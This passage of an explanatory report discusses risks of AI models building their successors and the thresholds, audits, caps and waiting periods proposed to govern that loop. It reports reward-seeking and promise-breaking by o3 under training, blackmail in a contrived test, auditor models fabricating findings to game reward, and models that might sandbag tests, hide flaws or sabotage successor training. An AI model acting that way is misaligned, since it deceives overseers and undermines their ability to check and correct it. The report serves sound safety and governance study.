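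### Traits that pass through training data

In many of the self-improvement methods that Yang and colleagues survey, a model's output is used to train later versions. This is how capabilities accumulate, and it can also pass on unwanted traits. An obvious precaution is to delete training examples that display those traits.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, showed that filtering a model's output can fail to stop its traits from passing to a model trained on that output. They told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers. Training a second copy of the original model on these sequences raised the rate at which it named the owl as its favourite animal from about 12% to more than 60%. In another experiment, the number-writing model was misaligned, and the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations,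 such as 666. The model trained on the rest still gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with below 1% for comparison models.

The effect did not appear when the two models had different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain that when two networks start from the same weights, training one to imitate the other on anything tends to make it more like the other in general. A successor pretrained from scratch should therefore be less exposed to this effect than one that continues from its predecessor's weights. But traits can also pass on in more ordinary ways, such as through examples that show them too faintly for a filter to detect.

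Evidence from a commercial model suggests that filtering often falls short in practice too. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained on examples written by a teacher model but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. It had three traits that other models lacked: it expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Engels and Nanda traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits, but dropping the prompts did not. The teacher had less effect on negative emotion.

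They discuss seven possible reasons why filtering fails, including subliminal learning, but still don't know exactly which examples carry the traits. This makes it harder to keep unwanted traits out of a line of models by inspecting the data each one generates for the next. However, their results also suggest that a teacher's good traits are fairly easy to pass on.

Other evidence suggests that good behaviour learned in training can extend to situations the training did not cover. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in traits such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction, using realistic situations from health, science and education. OpenAI, where they work, reports improvements on dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and says they persisted under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging for a single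 generation, but it does not show that a model trained this way would pass the traits on to a model it built.

### Traits that training rewards

A successor can also develop a trait it did not inherit, because training rewards that trait. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, an automated grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, observers cannot tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

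In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what a model believed about its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run and trained two copies of each version, each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

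| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 percentage points earlier in training and 78 points later. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 evaluations of trivial preferences about coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. On average, the models again sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, changed comparatively little.

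The grader's preferences were put in training documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code that users would prefer.

The versions of o3 in the study had no safety training, so the numbers do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger in some evaluations than in others. The documents seem to have made honesty more prominent generally, since the earlier version broke its promise less often after reading either set. The study also covers a single training run, not a series of models. But if every successor goes through reinforcement learning, the same pressure will act on each one, and in a closed loop the grader will be another AI. A model that seeks the grader's approval will pass that AI's tests, whatever it would do with no grader present. Training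 can't easily remove this strategy either, because it gets the maximum score.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task in equal amounts. A trick that suits one kind earns reward in only 1% of tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in all of them. Developers add variety to make models more general, so they could encourage reward-seeking without meaning to.

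*Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a toy model. Even if reward-seeking starts out rarer, enough extra variety lets it dominate by the end of training. This result shows that the mechanism could work, but a toy model can't show how strong it is in a frontier model.

A trait's starting level matters too, because training can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes this as "rich-get-richer". A standard equation for selection shows a version of the effect:

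dx/dt = d × x(1 − x)

Here x is the share of the model's behaviour that shows the trait, and d is the extra reward the trait earns. For the same d, a trait that starts at 20% initially grows about 16 times as fast as one that starts at 1%. If the trait earns less reward than the alternatives, d is negative and the trait's share shrinks.

This suggests that data written by a predecessor could slightly raise a trait's starting level, and that reinforcement learning could then amplify or remove the trait, depending on what the grader rewards. But none of these studies followed a trait through a long chain of models, so nobody knows how often a small fault would grow.

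### How a small risk adds up

Suppose each new generation has a 2% chance (an invented figure) of acquiring a serious flaw that survives checking. If the generations are independent and nobody corrects a flaw later, the chance of getting through ten generations without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one serious flaw. Over 50 generations, that chance rises to about 64%.

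Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance that a flaw gets in within ten generations | Chance that the tenth model has one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent 2% risks, no later correction | 18% | 18% |
| One company in five has a 10% risk each time, the rest have none | 13% | 13% |
| Checks miss 80% of flaws instead of 20% | 57% | 57% |
| Each new generation has a 50% chance of removing an existing flaw | 18% | 4% |
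| Each new generation has only a 5% chance of removing it | 18% | 15% |
| The risk starts at 2% and halves each time | 4% | 4% |

If one company in five uses faulty methods, the average risk is still 2% per generation, but the flaws are correlated because they come from the same methods. A randomly chosen company is therefore less likely to have any flaws, but a company that finds one should expect more. In the extreme case, where one shared cause affects either every generation or none, the total risk stays at 2% however long the chain is.

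An undetected flaw is more likely when the checker tends to miss the kinds of flaws the successor tends to have. If a successor has a 10% chance of developing a flaw and the checks miss 20% of flaws, the risk of an undetected flaw is 2% per generation. But a checker closely related to the model that built the successor may miss the same flaws that model missed. If it misses 80% of flaws, the risk rises to 8% per generation, or about a 57% chance of at least one undetected flaw over ten generations.

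Later correction helps a great deal, but it can't undo harm a flawed model has already done. It also requires that something outside the flaw's influence can find the flaw. A model that hides its flaw, or weakens the tests for the next generation, could lower the chance of correction from 50% towards 5%. People who still inspect the models independently therefore matter more than their share of the work suggests.

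### Leaving alignment to the models

The best hope for a closed loop is that the risk shrinks with each generation because aligned models get better at aligning their successors. An aligned model would try to make its successor aligned, might understand the technology better than any person does, and could work on the problem continuously. Anthropic suggests that such models might find solutions that people have not, or be wise enough to halt development if they could not find any. But Anthropic says this is among the things it is least certain about. A misaligned model trying to preserve its own aims would have just as much reason to work on its successor.

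In Anthropic's April 2026 trial, Claude agents did much better than two human researchers at studying whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The result is good evidence that AI can do some of this research. A model would face a very similar problem in checking a more capable successor.

But the agents could measure their progress because people had supplied a scoring rubric and the task had known correct answers. We have no known correct answer to whether a superhuman successor will stay honest when nobody can check its work. Agents that have learned to please a grader may also find ways to raise a score without solving the underlying problem. The method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind a loop would be building.

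AI auditors face a similar problem. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours that the researchers planted. The first two reward schemes failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. It did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model, and when half of the training was on models with nothing to find. The auditor then scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms.

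This is real progress, partly because a small model learned to audit about as well as a much larger one. But the researchers knew which flaws they had planted, so they could see that the early auditors were cheating. Nobody would know which flaws a new successor model had. Rosu and Wang also cite a recent test in which auditing systems already in use largely failed against models hardened to resist them.

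These difficulties strengthen Conitzer's objection that building an AI to do all the alignment research would be the last alignment work people did. Once that AI starts the loop and people have no further part in it, its later research can't correct any misalignment it started with. Conitzer allows a possible exception if the AI could simulate people faithfully, which would provide more human input, but nobody can do that today. A less faithful simulation would rely on the AI's own learned model of people, and its alignment would probably already depend on that model.

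The objection is strong against handing everything over to AI at once, but much weaker against using AI for most of the research while people keep testing the results, because an imperfect system that accepts correction can still improve. This keeps the loop open, and it works only while people understand enough to correct the system. Conitzer's impression is that even the people most enthusiastic about automated alignment research do not feel at all ready for recursive self-improvement today.

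## Setting thresholds for stronger safeguards

If even supporters of recursive self-improvement aren't ready for it, developers need a way to tell when it is getting close and a plan for how to respond. Several companies have published thresholds for this purpose.

A useful threshold specifies a quantity, a level, the evidence needed to show that the level has been reached, who decides whether it has, and what happens next. A drink-driving limit, for example, sets a level of alcohol in the blood. A breath or blood test supplies the evidence, a court decides, and a conviction brings a ban. The limit could not be enforced without both the test and the ban. The companies' thresholds for automated AI research specify a quantity and usually some kind of level, but they are weaker on evidence, who decides, and what happens next.

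### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI R&D that can be met in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI progress has doubled in speed or that Anthropic expects it to. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

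Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. A doubled rate would therefore mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to grow 27-fold. The new rate also has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

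When it meets the threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. Another goal was to be better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, nearly three months early, with an automated system that it compared with outsiders' attacks on its biological weapons filters.

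Anthropic recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that no user, thief or insider, including its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also argue that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Because AI may have done much of the research behind these arguments, the developer should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own, though it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that its rivals are doing the same.

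According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promises that at this threshold it will pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap whatever its rivals do. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments. The company's own list of measures does not include slowing or stopping development.

This is a large change from Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. The February 2026 version dropped the promise to keep risk acceptably low regardless of competitors. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but it also means the promise is weakest during a race, when a company has the most reason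 to break it.

Four more versions followed by July, and the last, version 3.4, was still Anthropic's policy at the start of December. In February, the threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic acknowledged in April that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and chose the first meaning. Cotra estimates that researchers might have to work about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress, so the second meaning would set a much lower threshold.

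The policy has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which applies when companies rely heavily on AI systems that could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic's main example is AI used inside AI companies, where it could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. This threshold can apply long before progress doubles, so it better fits the danger of a corrupted successor.

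### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, made AI self-improvement one of three risk categories that the company tracks. The previous version had treated it as part of a model's general autonomy. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI R&D. As evidence of this, OpenAI would accept either a superhuman research agent or a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

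The High level requires stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. A halt is a firmer consequence than Anthropic's, but it comes later. A company making progress four times as fast as in 2024 would be well past a doubling and could still fall short of OpenAI's fivefold sign. The High level may come too early, because a good coding agent might already meet it.

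Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels for AI research. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the lower level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. It reaches the higher level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The February 2025 version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. The September version omits this figure, which gives the company more room to decide what counts as substantial.

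DeepMind recommends stronger protection against theft of its models at each level. In September 2025 it also extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that reach these levels. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a model can speed up research on its successor without ever going on sale.

### Rules in Europe and California

Neither of the main sets of government rules treats recursive self-improvement as a separate risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. An appendix lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that could create a risk,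 so the Code addresses recursive self-improvement mainly as a possible cause of loss of control.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not mention automated AI research. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's or user's control, but only if the incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. A doubling in the speed of a company's research would not by itself meet that definition. The law does require large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, where a self-improvement loop would run.

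SB 53 also requires these developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds, and it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their framework. This could make a voluntary threshold enforceable. However, Anthropic deals with the law's definitions in a separate compliance framework, so missing a goal in its Responsible Scaling Policy does not necessarily violate the law.

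### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its assessments in risk reports every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report and decide whether development can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, receive the decision afterwards. They must approve the report themselves only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk already posed by other companies' models.

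In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the model could not easily take over the job of an entry-level researcher. Models had saturated the relevant tests, so much of the argument rested on the staff survey, which METR found weak.

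METR judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Besides the problems with the survey, METR found that Anthropic had overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully automated anything. From the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, and published a second review to cover the changes, but it still directs readers to the original.

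In its August report, which described models as of 15 July, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Brinsa's blog post on the 186-page document, says Anthropic was noticeably less confident in that rating than before because the best task-based tests had saturated. The argument about acceleration had also become a close call, since Anthropic's private estimate was just under two. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers of the public version than "less than two".

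In November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early-warning threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arises. A company defeats that purpose if it treats low risk as a reason to say it hasn't crossed the threshold.

Outside review also depends partly on Anthropic's own judgement. The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers models past the automated R&D threshold and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. If Anthropic decides that its models are just below the threshold, the policy doesn't require an external review of that decision. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review anyway, but *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report. METR's review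 took place because Anthropic had given METR access for a wider assessment.

That review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date the August report covered. Brinsa argues that when a model helps build its successor, oversight must happen during such a delay or not at all. This is a good point, since a developer can complete a large training run in about three months.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed it

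Cotra went further than METR. After reading METR's acceleration assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, she personally concluded that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July. Both views could be right, since Cotra was writing in November.

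The answer also depends on the baseline. On METR's central estimates, Anthropic was progressing at 1.9 times its old rate and would have reached about 1.2 times that rate without AI. AI therefore made progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The policy requires a doubling relative to both the old rate and the rate expected without AI. METR's range of uncertainty includes a doubling, so this calculation doesn't refute Cotra, but "about twice as fast" is too imprecise to settle whether the threshold has been met.

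Anthropic's next statement came four days after Cotra's post, in the documents for its planned sale of shares. Zinner traces how the wording changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

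The two statements are consistent, because one is about a single model and the other about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic was also right to take expectations into account, since the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmarks show it. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had read. Forecasts in this area can also be badly wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

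Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It later paused the release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That pause was not among the measures that the policy attaches to this threshold.

### Precise thresholds and vague ones

These disputes reflect a dilemma, because a precise threshold can be checked but measures only a proxy for the danger, and either can change without the other. One warning sign that once seemed sensible was AI automating an entry-level researcher's job. A company could double its pace with AI that still can't do every part of that job, so staying below the threshold would be poor evidence of safety. Crossing it might also mean very little, since an AI that could do the whole job might make little difference if chips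 were scarce.

People can adapt a vague threshold as they learn more about the danger, but it can't constrain a company that would rather not stop, because words such as "dramatic" and "substantially" leave the decision to whoever interprets them. Anthropic concedes much of this in its policy. It says it can't yet specify in advance which tests will show that a developer has passed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead. It adds that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument.

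The 25 people whom Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether to set regulatory "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments, but almost all of them favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The interviewers quote an international statement from Beijing: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Like other rules about self-modification, this might not cover an AI that trains a separate successor, and a company could comply by having someone approve everything without reading it.

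Transparency is easier to agree on because nobody has to know in advance where the danger lies. But it helps only if somebody can act on what companies disclose. The published evidence about Anthropic's acceleration did not force any particular decision.

Using the two kinds of threshold for different purposes could ease the dilemma. A precise threshold could trigger an outside investigation, which is cheap enough to tolerate false alarms. The investigators could then use a broader standard to decide whether the company needs costly safeguards. Anthropic raises part of this idea in its policy, suggesting that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding consequences. Under its current rule, however, an outside review becomes compulsory only after the company concludes that it has crossed the main threshold.

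### Choosing what to measure

A threshold could be based on what AI can do, how much of the work it does, how fast progress is, or how well people understand that progress.

| Quantity | When it would trigger | How a company could avoid triggering it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Before staff start using a model, if the tests are hard enough | Choose tests that the model happens to fail |
| Automation share | As the company hands over work, perhaps before progress speeds up | Count a quick approval as close supervision |
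| Acceleration | After several models show a faster trend, unless forecasts count | Choose a baseline when progress was already fast |
| Human understanding | When reviewers start to miss serious faults | Test reviewers with faults that are easy to find |

Capability thresholds can give the earliest warning, but the level a company sets matters as much as what it measures. Anthropic's first case, full replacement of its researchers, would come very late. Zinner reports that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to that point, even as Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met under the other case. A misaligned model could also deliberately do badly on capability tests, a weakness that other types of threshold mostly lack.

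Automation share is more directly relevant to whether a loop is closing, and a company can measure it while the work is going on, though it would have to do so often. The share of Anthropic's AI R&D that AI did under light supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months, and the company can leave up to six months between risk reports. The share could have passed a 10% threshold and risen well beyond it before the next report.

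Acceleration is harder to fake outright, since a company would have to misreport the scores of many models, but it is easy to dispute. METR's alternative methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company and its critics could both choose defensible methods and get estimates on opposite sides of two. An outside body could reduce this problem by setting the baseline and method before anyone sees the results.

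Human understanding is closest to what people fear losing, and they could lose it while a company's pace of progress still looked normal. None of the three companies' thresholds for AI research measures understanding, although Anthropic has warned investors that it may lose visibility into processes that could become difficult for any group of people to understand and control. Companies could measure it using Apollo Research's idea of slipping flawed proposals into the approval process. For example, a company might have to stop delegating more work if its reviewers missed more than one planted fault in ten. Outsiders would have to create the faults and keep them secret, and the test would cover only the kinds of fault that people could think of.

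A different approach is to look at how a company has set up its AI systems, regardless of their scores. Jackson asks which configurations of self-improving AI call for stronger safeguards. A hypothetical rule might require outside approval whenever the same AI system can change both how a successor is trained and the tests it must pass. An inspector could check this from the system's permissions, before anything went wrong and without estimating the pace of progress. A company could try to evade the rule by splitting the permissions between two copies of the same model, so the rule would have to treat the copies as one system.

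## Limiting or pausing the loop

Proposed limits on AI R&D would apply once a company crosses a threshold. Some would require people to approve certain steps or to understand the work. Others would restrict how much compute goes into research, how fast capabilities grow, or how soon a new model may start doing research. Still others would stop the process entirely.

### Slowing progress and weakening the feedback

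In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, fewer researchers or chips slow AI progress but don't weaken the feedback that makes one gain lead to another. To weaken the feedback, a limit has to reduce how much a better model helps with research, how much of that help reaches its successor, or how much laboratories gain from one another's advances. A longer delay before an improvement leads to better research only limits how fast gains can amplify.

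In Burtsev's scenarios, laboratories that share their advances freely get from artificial general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years with 20% less research effort than the baseline, while competitors in a global race take about four and a half years with 20% more. The inputs are invented, and the race also has a longer delay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing. It does show that cutting research budgets might achieve little if something else strengthened the feedback.

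Slowing the pace is still worthwhile because it gives people more time to study each model, whether or not gains amplify one another. Nobody has measured how strong the feedback is at any company, so a government that tried only to weaken it would not know when it had done enough.

### Human approval

The simplest limit requires a person to approve certain steps, such as starting a large training run, letting a new model work on research, or allowing agents to change the tests that a successor must pass. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes principles for legislation that include a version of this. Under the principles, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and the government could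 block either step if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

If a rule requires human approval for each run, an inspector can easily check compliance by comparing the list of runs with the list of approvals. The company can also set its computers to block a run until a named person enters a credential. It is harder to tell whether the approvals make a difference. They weaken the feedback only if people sometimes refuse, because refusals keep some of the AI's contributions out of the successor. If people approve everything, the rule only adds a short delay.

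A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety would require human "approval and assistance" before an AI system could copy or improve itself. Assistance is the stronger condition, because a process that needs human help is an open loop by definition. But a company could meet this condition by giving people trivial tasks in the process.

People can also supervise and approve work without understanding it. Anthropic counts AI as leading a task when the AI does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the result. They also quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes a stage of AI adoption in which "the loop is fully closed" and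 people only step in for exceptions. Cherny says Anthropic is one stage short of that and moving towards it.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly. In a comprehension audit, a company's staff would explain a piece of work to independent experts, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If the staff couldn't explain it, the company would have to stop building on the work until they could.

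The auditors would ideally come from outside the company and spend months inside it, with access to its code, experiments and plans. They need as much technical expertise as the staff they question. They examine one "contribution" at a time, such as a change to the training recipe, a new dataset, or an experiment and its conclusions. Hundreds of agents may have worked on a contribution, but whoever directed the work and accepted the results answers for all of it. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as staff spending less time inspecting what their agents produce.

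The staff responsible for the work don't know about the audit while the auditors prepare. They then get short notice of a meeting lasting perhaps 90 minutes, so they have little time to cram. Staff may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or answer questions. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it fails, and they follow up when an answer sounds rehearsed. They grade only what the team understood when it did the work.

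| Subject | Understanding that staff must show |
|---|---|
| The design, how the software behaves, and how the team reached its decisions | Thorough |
| The main findings and the analysis of results | Good familiarity and proper care |
| The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than is normal in the industry |

Nobody has to know everything, but at least one person on the team must be able to answer each important question.

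The audit result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less critical areas and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap causes a failure. The team must stop developing the work, and the company must hold back any system that depends on it, even from internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that keeps failing, or fails on a critical system, loses its authority to release anything, and the company must undo the affected releases and add safeguards. The team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

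A company wouldn't need to audit every contribution. If staff don't understand a quarter of the contributions they are responsible for, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand one in 20, it takes 90 audits for the same chance. But a single failure shows only that there is a problem, and estimating how common such failures are would take many more audits.

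A failed audit weakens the feedback by keeping a contribution out of the successor, at least for a while. Audits would also tie the pace of AI R&D to how fast people can learn what their agents have done. This is the point of the proposal, but it also gives a company in a race a reason to want lenient auditors. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that auditors may hesitate to fail a company they depend on for income or access. They suggest that a strong remedy is to make audits compulsory and not let the company choose its auditor.

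Evidence that human review is under strain comes from a study of public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. Regular contributors typically submitted nearly three times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% on other changes. This is roughly what would happen if reviewers wrote the same number of comments across much more code, so they may be working as hard as before and still falling behind. However, public projects may be a poor guide to what happens inside frontier companies.

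The main weakness of comprehension audits is that staff don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does. A team could explain every part of its training software without knowing whether the resulting model is honest, so it could pass an audit while building a misaligned successor. The exemption is unavoidable because nobody fully understands such models. Bodkin and colleagues describe the audits as an early warning and a brake, and accept that they would not make automated research safe. The audits are also untested in practice, and the proposed pilot would not require the company to stop anything.

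### Limits on compute and capability growth

A compute cap would restrict how many chips a company could use for AI R&D, whether for experiments or for the agents doing the research. The company could still use its other chips to serve customers. Amodei favours blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, prefers caps. Counting chips takes less judgement than deciding which models to block, and Lifland thinks disputes over those decisions are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment.

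Inspectors could check compliance by visiting data centres and examining records of how the chips were used. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments work with data-centre operators on procedures for incidents, including ways to pause particular AI R&D workloads. However, a company can use the same chips to serve customers, run safety experiments or train a successor model, so it could evade the cap by mislabelling its work.

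Better software would also make a fixed compute cap less effective. If efficiency triples in a year, the same chips can then do about three times as much research, and the regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds to offset this. This is a serious problem for a rule meant to prevent a software-driven intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no extra chips. A cap mainly slows self-improvement, although Burtsev notes that more compute can also strengthen the feedback, so a very tight cap might weaken it.

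A speed limit would apply to capabilities themselves. Ord mentions a maximum increase per month and enforced pauses when models reach certain levels. A regulator might choose an index of benchmark scores and forbid a company from using any model that scored too far above its previous one. Evaluators would have to test every internal model, because the company could otherwise hide its best one.

This kind of limit works whether the progress comes from chips, people or AI. But nobody knows a model's exact score until after training, when somebody could already steal or misuse it. Measurements of progress are also too imprecise to enforce a tight limit, as the wide range of METR's estimates for Anthropic shows. A company could also concentrate on skills that the index leaves out, which might include research ability, the skill that matters most to the loop.

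### Waiting before a new model does research

Under a waiting period, a company could train a new model but not immediately use it to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days for frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, which an agency could lengthen. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using new models for research aimed at improving the capabilities of later ones (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

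In Burtsev's model, a waiting period would lower the maximum rate of amplification by lengthening the delay. With the six-month delay that Burtsev assumes, an extra 14 days would lower the maximum by about 7%, and an extra 60 to 90 days would lower it by 25% to 33%. The same wait has more effect as development speeds up. If the delay had shrunk to a month, 14 days would lower the maximum by about a third. These figures assume that the full wait is added to the delay.

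The wait also sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If every company observed even a short wait, growth therefore could not approach a vertical asymptote, though it could still be extremely fast.

Lifland modelled how long these rules would delay automation. A 60–90 day wait, starting in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI R&D by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to the rule throughout the acceleration. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain, and would like a longer wait.

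Häggström had earlier likened the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might come between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would total at most 84 days. That is little time to solve alignment, but each wait could be long enough to catch an obvious fault before a model starts work on its successor.

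An evaluator inside the company could check compliance using records of who used the new model and for what. The definitions are easier to abuse, because a company could release many small updates and argue that none advances the frontier, or use the new model for safety research or engineering that also helps with capabilities.

Anthropic has also tried to limit how outsiders use its models to build AI. Futurism reports that when the company released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made the model less effective at requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Willison objected to a model that would silently give worse answers to slow down other people's research. Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers. In Burtsev's model, the restriction could have weakened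 the feedback between laboratories by reducing how much the others gained from Anthropic's progress. It would also have protected Anthropic's lead, which made the safety argument harder to trust.

### What companies have paused

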